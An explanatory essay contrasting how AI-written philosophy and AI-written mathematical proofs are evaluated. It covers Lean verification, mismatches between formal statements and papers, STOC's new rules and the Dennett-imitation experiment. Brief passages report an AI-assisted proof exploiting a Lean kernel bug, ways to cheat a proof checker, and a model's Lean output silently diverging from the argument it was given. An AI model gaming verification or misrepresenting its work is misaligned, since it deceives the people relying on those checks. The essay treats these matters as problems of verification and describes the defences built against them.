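# Judging AI-Written Philosophy Compared with Judging AI-Written Proofs

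## What it means to judge a proof or a philosophical argument

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to write responses to prompts. They now write both mathematical proofs and philosophical essays, and researchers have tried to judge the quality of both. The method for proofs is fairly clear. A reader or a piece of software checks each step against fixed rules. Philosophical essays have no such check, so experts judge them, and the experts disagree about the answers to philosophical questions and, to some extent, about what makes an answer good.

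The difference is easiest to see in two short texts. The one on the left is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the one on the right is an old argument against free will.

| A proof | A philosophical argument |
|---|---|
| Let m and n be even, so that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. | If the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, then nobody acts freely. |
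| Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). | The past and the laws of nature fix everything people do. |
| Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is even. | Therefore nobody acts freely. |

Anyone who doubts the proof can point to the line they doubt and check it against a rule. The first line applies the definition of "even". The second substitutes and factors out 2. The third uses the fact that the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number, then applies the definition again. Checking these steps requires no opinions about numbers, and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can also do it. Some questions about the proof have no set procedure for answering them, such as whether it explains why the result holds or only establishes it, and whether it gives too much detail for its audience.

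A procedure can also check whether the conclusion of the free-will argument follows from its premises. With letters in place of everything except the logical words, the argument reads "if P then Q; P; therefore Q." Any argument of that form leads from true premises to a true conclusion, so nobody has to think about freedom to check the logic. Judging whether the premises are true does require thinking about freedom, and philosophers disagree about them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reported a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, most of whom favoured views that reject one of the premises, even though the argument is valid. Of the respondents, 59.2% accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if physical causes determine what they do, which means rejecting the first premise. Another 18.8% favoured libertarianism, which in this debate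 is the view that people are free and that freedom is incompatible with determinism, which means rejecting the second. Only 11.2% thought there is no free will.

Part of the trouble is that the word "freely" can mean different things. In *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, the philosopher Jim Pryor warns students about this kind of ambiguity with a three-line argument: a fetus is a person, it is wrong to kill a person, so it is wrong to kill a fetus. He explains that on some readings of "person" the first premise is obvious and the second controversial, while on others the second looks better but the first becomes unclear. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. So even though there is a procedure for checking whether a conclusion follows, someone must first decide what the sentences mean.

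### Validity and soundness

Logicians distinguish valid arguments from sound ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are actually true. The encyclopedia's example of a valid but unsound argument is that all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid argument with true premises and a true conclusion is easier to mistake for a good one. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, every pope lives in the Vatican, John Paul II lives in the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. The premises and conclusion were all true in his lifetime, but the argument is invalid, because an argument of the same form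 would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since both are round. So a judge who finds a flaw in an argument has not shown that its conclusion is false.

A judge who finds no hole in an argument still has to assess its premises and how they relate to the conclusion. "Nobody acts freely, therefore nobody acts freely" is valid, and if there is no free will it is also sound. But it is worthless, because no one who doubted the conclusion could accept the premise. Philosophers tend to want an argument whose premises have some support of their own, so that it might persuade someone who is undecided. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, calls this "dialectical power", and thinks that many philosophers can agree an argument has it while disagreeing about how persuasive the argument is in the end. The judge then has to consider whether the point is new and whether it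 matters.

Mathematics avoids most of this because a proof begins from axioms that hardly anyone in the field would deny. Philosophical arguments for strong conclusions nearly always contain a premise that, in Chalmers's phrase, opponents can deny "without too much cost", and so they deny it. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematics in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. When Chalmers wrote, about ten of Hilbert's problems had clear solutions that everyone accepted, and seven more had partial ones. None of Russell's had led to universal agreement. Chalmers says his claim is about what communities accept. A premise that many philosophers deny may still be true, and some people may even know that it is.

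### Four questions about a text

Tests of AI writing often fail to separate four questions: who wrote the text, whether it sounds like a particular person or like the profession in general, whether it is good, and whether its conclusion is true.

Authorship appeals to experimenters largely because they know the answer and can mark every guess right or wrong. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested a model that they had trained further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Because quality itself is hard to measure, they used experts' ability to pick out Dennett's own answers as an "indirect quality measure". This assumes that what gives a text away also makes it worse. That is sometimes true, but a habit of punctuation can reveal the author of an excellent paragraph, and a dull paragraph by a famous philosopher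 may be easy to imitate.

Whether a text sounds like a particular philosopher is also separate from whether its reasoning holds up. A skilled parodist can sound more like a philosopher than the philosopher usually does, and a philosopher who changes her mind may write something that her own readers would be sure was not hers.

Philosophy teachers regularly distinguish between how well a paper is argued and whether its conclusion is true. Pryor tells students that he and his fellow graders do not mark a paper by whether they agree with its conclusion, and may not agree among themselves about what the correct conclusion is, but "will have no trouble agreeing" about how well the student argues for it. He lists three criteria: understanding of the issues, quality of the arguments, and clear, organised writing. Some journal editors also seem to rely on this distinction. For *Social Biases and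 Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (2011), Carole Lee and Christian Schunn sent a short survey to the editors of 25 general philosophy journals. Seventeen replied, and half gave some thought to choosing reviewers whose views opposed the author's. That makes sense only if reviewers can recognise good work that defends a conclusion they reject. Mathematicians have little need for the distinction, since a correct proof establishes that its conclusion is true unless the axioms themselves are at fault, though the proof can still be ugly or unilluminating.

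### How the tests work

In a recognition test, judges try to identify which of several texts a human, or a named human, wrote. If a judge sees ten sets of answers and picks the human's answer in seven of them, the score is 70%.

That number means little without the chance rate, the share of correct answers that pure guessing would give. With two options it is 50%, and with five it is 20%. A group that is right half the time has therefore done no better than chance in a two-option test, but has shown considerable skill in a five-option one. Luck also matters more when the test is short. Someone who guesses at ten five-option questions will get two right on average, but has about a 12% chance of getting four or more. Researchers say that machine texts are indistinguishable from human ones when judges cannot reliably separate them in a given test. Longer texts, better-informed judges or a chance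 to ask follow-up questions might change the result.

In blind grading, graders score texts for quality without knowing, or being asked to guess, who or what wrote them. If twenty human essays average 68 out of 100 and twenty machine essays average 71, the graders' opinions of machines should not explain the three-point difference. But a grader who recognises a model's style may still mark the text down or up because of it.

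There are good reasons to hide authors' names from the people judging their work. In a 1982 experiment described by Lee and Schunn, Peters and Ceci took articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them. The evaluators cited serious flaws of method and apparently believed that they were judging the work. In philosophy, 90% of the journals in Lee and Schunn's sample concealed the author from reviewers, but the editors knew who the author was at about 81% of the journals, and most editors reject some papers before any reviewer sees them. Even proofs need this protection, because the supposed author can affect how mathematicians judge them. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians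 evaluated six arguments, supposedly by colleagues or by undergraduates. Their verdicts on identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

Rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same text. If two graders each pass or fail 100 essays and give the same verdict on 80, they agree 80% of the time. Here too, guessing alone can produce high agreement. Two graders who each pass 90% of essays at random will agree on about 82 of 100, because they will both pass about 81 and both fail about one. High agreement can also come from a narrow task. Lee and Schunn had two people code the tone of conference reviews on five-point scales that defined each number (a 5 for negativity required several inflammatory comments). The coders reached over 90% agreement on a random sample of 100 reviews. Coders can agree on a review's tone and still disagree about whether the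 review was fair.

### Two ways to disagree about quality

A quality standard is whatever makes one answer better than another in a field, whether or not people in the field agree on it. When graders disagree about a philosophical essay, their disagreement could have two quite different explanations.

Judges may share criteria but apply them differently. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought this was normal even in physics. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he argued that scientists choosing between rival theories all care about accuracy and a handful of other virtues, but that each criterion is imprecise enough for people to differ legitimately about a concrete case, and that the criteria repeatedly conflict. Two philosophy graders can both value clarity and originality and still disagree about an original paper that is hard to follow. Lee and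 Schunn make much the same point about peer review, and add that a field's culture can shape how its members apply a common standard. In the reviews they coded, all from one cognitive science conference, 13% of reviews of philosophy submissions contained inflammatory negative comments, against 7% for psychology, although the philosophy reviews noted just as many good points. Both the submissions and the reviewers differed between the two fields, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

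Graders may also hold different criteria. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which aim of philosophy is most important and let them choose more than one. Of the respondents, 55.8% chose understanding, 42.2% chose truth or knowledge, and 31.2% chose wisdom. They split more sharply over methods. Conceptual analysis was among the most useful or important methods for 70.9%, and 11.6% rejected it, but experimental philosophy, which studies people's philosophical judgments empirically, had slightly more opponents (35.9%) than supporters (32.6%). An essay built on survey data could meet all of one grader's standards while another grader rejects its method from the start, and reading it more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

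Mathematicians also have disagreements of this kind, which is a reason not to exaggerate the contrast with philosophy. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept it. Those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after hearing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. This suggests that they had a different idea of what a proof requires, since they could easily have corrected an oversight. Still, the disagreement seems to have limits. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed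 about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as atypical, but reached a strong consensus that the ordinary proofs were valid.

Judges can also agree where no procedure exists. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians how explanatory several proofs of one proposition were. No rule decides this, but they found an extremely high level of agreement. Disciplines differ in how much their judges agree. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed academics on funding panels and found a great deal of consensus among historians about which projects deserved money, but internal disagreement in English and anthropology about what excellence is, according to University Affairs' *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*. In an interview that Harry quoted in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers*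 (2009), she called philosophy a "problem discipline" because philosophers do not believe that outsiders are qualified to evaluate their work. If philosophers are right, a test of AI-written philosophy needs them as judges, and any disagreements among them would affect its results.

We can't tell from a single overall score which kind of disagreement two graders have. Suppose one gives an essay 80 and the other gives it 50. If they also score clarity, originality and strength of argument separately, and those scores match, then they weigh the criteria differently, or one of them cares about something that isn't on the list. If the separate scores differ too, the graders disagree at least partly about how to apply the criteria, and discussing examples might narrow the disagreement.

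## How AI-written proofs are judged

A proof assistant also gives a single verdict, pass or fail, but in this case we can say exactly what the verdict covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Lean for their recent proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and their proofs. The earlier proof that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
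    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if m and n are each twice some whole number, then m + n is too. The last three lines are the proof. They call the two whole numbers a and b, give a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and do the arithmetic with "omega", a program that searches for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers. Lean expands these lines into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference. As the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026), no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. Bugs in omega or mistakes by a language model that wrote the proof therefore do little harm, because the kernel rejects bad inferences.

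The Lean version of an AI-written proof usually comes last. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for ten results the company published in August 2026, its model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Readers therefore get an English text and a Lean text, and Lean's kernel checks only the Lean text.

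### What a pass guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, as long as the kernel works properly and the author hasn't cheated. An author can easily cheat by using the keyword "sorry" to skip a step or by declaring extra axioms, including the theorem itself, but software can detect both. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, takes a separately written statement and a list of permitted axioms, and checks that the submitted proof establishes that statement using only those axioms. How much of this checking is necessary depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between a proof you wrote yourself, one by someone you trust, and one by someone trying to trick you.

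The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry" and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. A second, independently written kernel called nanoda should have caught the error, but the copy used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that let the proof through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the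 model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof of its consistency, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The proof is also slightly circular, since the official kernel checked it. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different histories. Breitner also hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without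 being asked to. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

Someone also has to run the check, which can be difficult for the largest proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at it, his computer quickly ran out of memory. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

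### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

No kernel can check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore accept a proof of the statement's negation, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

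A slip in the other direction can make a hard theorem trivial. The twin prime conjecture says that however large a number N you choose, there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime. A hurried translation into Lean might be:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p > N → (p + 2).Prime)
```

In words, for every N there is a prime p such that, if p is greater than N, then p + 2 is prime. The "if" makes this trivial to prove, because we can choose p = 3 every time, and 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel will accept that proof even though it has nothing to do with large primes. The correct version requires that p is greater than N *and* that p + 2 is prime.

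Anyone who knows Lean can spot such a mistake in one line, but some statements are much longer. Lean's main library, Mathlib, which human experts check carefully, still lacks many of the definitions that advanced mathematics needs. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, according to Xena. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The list includes exceptional groups called sporadic groups, and the Xena blogger hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully.

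He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This theorem differs from the twin prime example because a mistake in the statement would probably make it impossible to prove. If one of the sporadic groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. So a successful proof is good evidence for a formal statement when most mistakes would make the statement false, and poor evidence when they would make it easier to prove. Someone who understands the mathematics has to work out which kind of statement it is.

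A simpler problem is that the Lean code may prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). (Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, gives the number of results as 337, which is probably a slip.) Xena counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI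 said only that it was sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and would add more. But someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer has checked its main result.

### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

Even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and so is the claim, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned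 a correct proof using the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check on the written argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time, and published a paper with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Another bound in the Lean code differs from the one in the paper and has a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say it needs the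 same peer review as any other because the Lean code establishes only that the theorem is true.

The answer to whether solutions can blow up doesn't depend on what the paper says about derivatives. But a reader who wants to use the lemma with four extra derivatives in their own work is relying on a step that no computer has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate mathematical prose into Lean faithfully in every case. They show that this problem is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which computers can't solve in general. Individual cases can still be manageable. Programmers often know whether their own programs will stop, and a mathematician can compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the three of them did. Checking a proof that runs to hundreds of pages this way would take far more work, because it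 has so many lemmas.

### Grading proofs written in prose

More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, so people have to judge them by reading. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of these papers because of a sign error, according to Xena. A sign error, which is a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, doesn't change how well the surrounding prose reads.

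Readers of research proofs also need to know the field. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading experts set from their own fields. Each problem requires a complete argument rather than a short answer that can be checked against a key, and OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Grading is easier at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because the problems have known solutions and the graders are used to marking many attempts at the same problem. Even there, a proof's style is a poor guide to its correctness.

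*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects reactions to the proofs that earned both companies' models gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad's graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Colin Fraser compared the two companies' proofs of the same problem and called OpenAI's "impenetrable". Ernest Davis thought Google's model, like every earlier language model, wrote smooth, elegant proofs that could go straight into a textbook, whether or not they were correct. He compared OpenAI's proofs to a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself.

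If Davis is right, a proof can read like an expert's and still be wrong. The false factorisation of p(x) is a small example, since it is brief, confident and laid out like a textbook answer. OpenAI's olympiad proofs show that a correct proof can read like a nervous student's. This makes grading harder for people, who can't check every line with equal care and have to choose which ones to check most closely. Elegance is some evidence of a human author's competence, because people who write elegant proofs have usually had a lot of practice at writing correct ones. It is much weaker evidence when a model writes everything elegantly.

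Graders may also disagree about how much justification a proof needs, as the mathematicians in Inglis and colleagues' survey seem to have done over a short calculus argument. Readers are more likely to miss things in a long research paper, so two referees may reach different verdicts just because they read different parts of it carefully.

If one referee thinks a step in a proof is obvious and another thinks it hides a gap, mathematicians can settle the dispute by trying to formalise the step. A successful attempt shows that the step is correct, and a failed one often shows what is missing. Philosophers can also formalise the logic of an argument, but this won't show whether a disputed premise is true.

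### Correct proofs that people can't follow

In October, OpenAI released several results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even finding a good approximate answer is intractable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, printed the messages she sent him that night in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It named earlier works without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. To find out the purpose of one central construction, she had to ask another OpenAI model, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

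The Unique Games paper has a Lean certificate, so her complaint was about something the kernel doesn't check. She was discussing only one paper, but other readers had similar trouble. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in The Conversation about a senior colleague who had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). That reaction is understandable, because unreadable papers by unknown authors used to be wrong nearly every time.

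OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases. Better writing would help, but a reader can follow every line of a proof and still feel that something is missing. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher whose paper was the starting point for one of OpenAI's proofs. He thought he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether a broader theory made it the obvious choice, or what else the techniques could prove. OpenAI had published a summary of the model's reasoning, but at the crucial point he found only "a leap of intuition".

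Some mathematicians think this kind of understanding is part of knowing a theorem. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as an appeal to authority, and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, in which someone tests the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points by trying to picture a line that meets it in three. Failing to picture one helps them see why the claim is true. Friedman thinks mathematicians build their intuition through many such attempts, and that a certificate lets them skip these attempts.

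Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Plenty of people use the classification of finite simple groups, but hardly anyone has read the whole proof, which was originally spread over a huge number of journal pages. If trusting colleagues is acceptable, trusting a kernel should be too, since it is better at catching errors. I think this argument justifies believing theorems that a kernel has checked. It is weaker as a defence of the October release, because a mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem can normally ask the colleague how the proof works. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Weinberg reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consults on its mathematics called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

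### Judging understanding at STOC 2027

The organisers of STOC (the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, have rewritten their rules with this problem in mind. The program committee argues in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. The committee worries about authors who come to the conference and can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

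The STOC committee also worries about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 editions each drew about 800, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or many more if it did nothing. It limited each author to five submissions. The public list on the STOC website has 1,665 papers, so the total exceeded the committee's range even with the limit.

STOC submissions are now public and carry their authors' names. The committee gives several reasons, including that authors should stand behind their work and that reviewers can use language models on a public paper without breaching confidentiality. The call for papers also requires every author to be human. STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023, which protected people from obscure institutions. The change removes that protection. Lance Fortnow, who never liked the old policy, welcomes the change in Computational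 Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) because he thinks a paper needs authors who can take responsibility for it.

The most unusual rule requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but an author has to give the talk and appear on screen. The video gives reviewers evidence about whether the authors understand what they have submitted. It can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof, so it doesn't help show that the result is true.

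STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", without considering its technical merits. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct solution to a famous problem, even with a Lean proof, because its author explained it badly. The committee says the paper is still the main thing under review.

Fortnow fears that judging the videos will hurt non-native English speakers and may introduce unconscious biases. Fluent speakers might also do better than they should, since someone can learn to give a good talk about a proof they don't understand, perhaps using a script from a language model. Fortnow thinks viewers would easily spot such a script. A few minutes of live questions would be a better test and closer to the committee's stated concern, but would be hard to arrange for 1,665 papers. The committee calls all of the new rules experiments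 and will tell authors its decisions on February 1, 2027.

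## Can experts tell a model's answers from Daniel Dennett's?

In the best-known test of AI-written philosophy, Schwitzgebel and colleagues in 2022 mixed Daniel Dennett's answers to ten philosophical questions with answers from a language model trained on his works, and asked people to pick out Dennett's. *Mind & Language* published the results online in 2023. The test hid who wrote each answer, whereas STOC's new rules put authors on screen so that reviewers can judge them along with their papers.

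Dennett wrote about consciousness, free will and religion. The team had earlier trained a model on the works of Immanuel Kant. Dennett suited the experiment partly because he was alive, so the team could ask him about the imitation, as team member Anna Strasser explained in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. He gave his permission, and the team agreed not to publish the model's text without his consent.

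### How the experiment worked

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, or trained it further, on 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett, according to Schwitzgebel (2025), in *DigiDan's "Mistake"*. Dennett wrote a paragraph answering each of the ten questions, which covered topics such as God, free will and whether dogs feel pain. The team then gave GPT-3 each question as an interview transcript that ended with Dennett's name, and the model continued it.

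Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Results*, describes how his team trimmed and chose the model's replies. If Dennett's answer was 60 words long, for example, they cut the model's text at the first full stop after it reached 55 words. They threw out replies that ended too early or contained the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", about a third of the total. For each question they kept the first four replies that passed, regardless of quality. They also made the dashes and quotation marks uniform so that punctuation wouldn't reveal which answer was Dennett's. Schwitzgebel later noticed that he had cut three of the 40 replies at the wrong length, but he found that leaving out those three questions would not have materially changed the results.

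The 425 participants came from three groups. Dennett and Strasser nominated 25 experts on Dennett's work. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, and 98 people with college degrees came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For each of the ten questions, the experts and blog readers guessed which of the five answers was Dennett's, then rated how much each answer sounded like something he might say.

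Most of the Prolific participants had probably never read Dennett, so they had a different task. They saw only five of the questions and read in their instructions that "a well known philosopher" had written one answer to each, and that a program trained on his works had written the other four. They earned an extra dollar if they got at least three right.

### What the three groups scored

| Group | People | Questions each | Average correct |
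|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 10 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 5 | 24% |
| Pure guessing | – | – | 20% |

People who retell this experiment often say the model fooled the experts. The Vice headline says the AI "successfully" impersonated Dennett, although the article gives the scores correctly. One reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) concluded that a machine could now produce new Dennetts "indistinguishable from the original".

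The experts could clearly tell Dennett's answers from the model's some of the time. They made 250 guesses between them and got about 128 right. Random guessing would get about 50 right, and would get more than 70 right only about once in a thousand tries. No expert got all ten questions right, only one got nine, and most got between three and eight. The experimenters were surprised because they had predicted a score of at least 80%, but that was their own hunch, so falling short of it isn't a failure by any independent standard.

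The ratings also favoured Dennett, though by less than one might expect. On a five-point scale, the model's answers averaged 2.3. Dennett's averaged only 3.5, between "somewhat like" and "a lot like" what he might say, even though the experts knew his work well.

The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, but they weren't representative of the public. Of these readers, 57% reported graduate degrees in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The Prolific participants did barely better than chance. Most of them presumably knew neither Dennett's work nor philosophy in general, so their low score doesn't show which kind of knowledge helps.

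### How often did the experts know?

An expert who has no idea which answer is Dennett's will still be right one time in five, so 51% correct overstates how often the experts recognised him. A simple calculation corrects for this. Suppose that on each question an expert either knows the answer or guesses at random among the five, and call the share of questions on which the expert knows p. The expert is right every time on those questions and a fifth of the time on the rest, so the expected score is:

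p + (1 − p)/5 = 0.2 + 0.8p

Setting this equal to 0.51 gives p = 0.31/0.8, or about 0.39. By this estimate, the experts knew Dennett's answer about 39% of the time, the blog readers about 35% and the Prolific participants about 5%. The predicted score of 80% would have required knowing it 75% of the time.

The same calculation also helps compare tests with different numbers of options. An expert who knows the answer 39% of the time and otherwise guesses would score about 69% on a test with two options.

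The assumption behind the calculation is too simple, though, as the hardest question shows. Only five of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer to the question of whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. That is exactly the chance rate, so the formula implies that all 25 guessed. If they had, each of the five answers should have received about five votes, but the model's four answers received 11, eight, one and zero. The experts had definite ideas about what Dennett would say, and most of those ideas led them to the wrong answer.

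Experts may also have narrowed the choice without ever being sure. Someone who could always rule out three of the five answers, and then guessed at random between the other two, would score 50% on average without ever recognising Dennett's. The overall score fits this explanation about as well as it fits experts knowing the answer 39% of the time. Asking the experts how confident they were in each guess would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

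### When the model sounded more like Dennett than Dennett did

Dennett answered the robot question by saying that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". The answer that 11 experts preferred was that some robots already have beliefs and desires, and it mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

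Schwitzgebel argues that these experts weren't ignorant of Dennett's work. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was perhaps best known for the view that something has beliefs if the best way to predict what it will do is to treat it as having them. By this standard a chess computer has beliefs, because people predict its moves by supposing that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect the queen. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots. He became much more sceptical about AI late in his career, but that scepticism takes up only a small part of the works the team trained the model on. The model's answer was therefore arguably more faithful to Dennett's books than his own answer. Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still thought of chess computers as a very limited kind of agent.

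So the test counted experts as wrong for remembering Dennett's most famous view. It measured whether they could identify what he wrote in 2022, which differs slightly from whether they knew his philosophy. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a chatbot that imitates Schwitzgebel, points out that there is also a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful imitation would only repeat sentences from the original works, so it would be no use for questions the philosopher never discussed.

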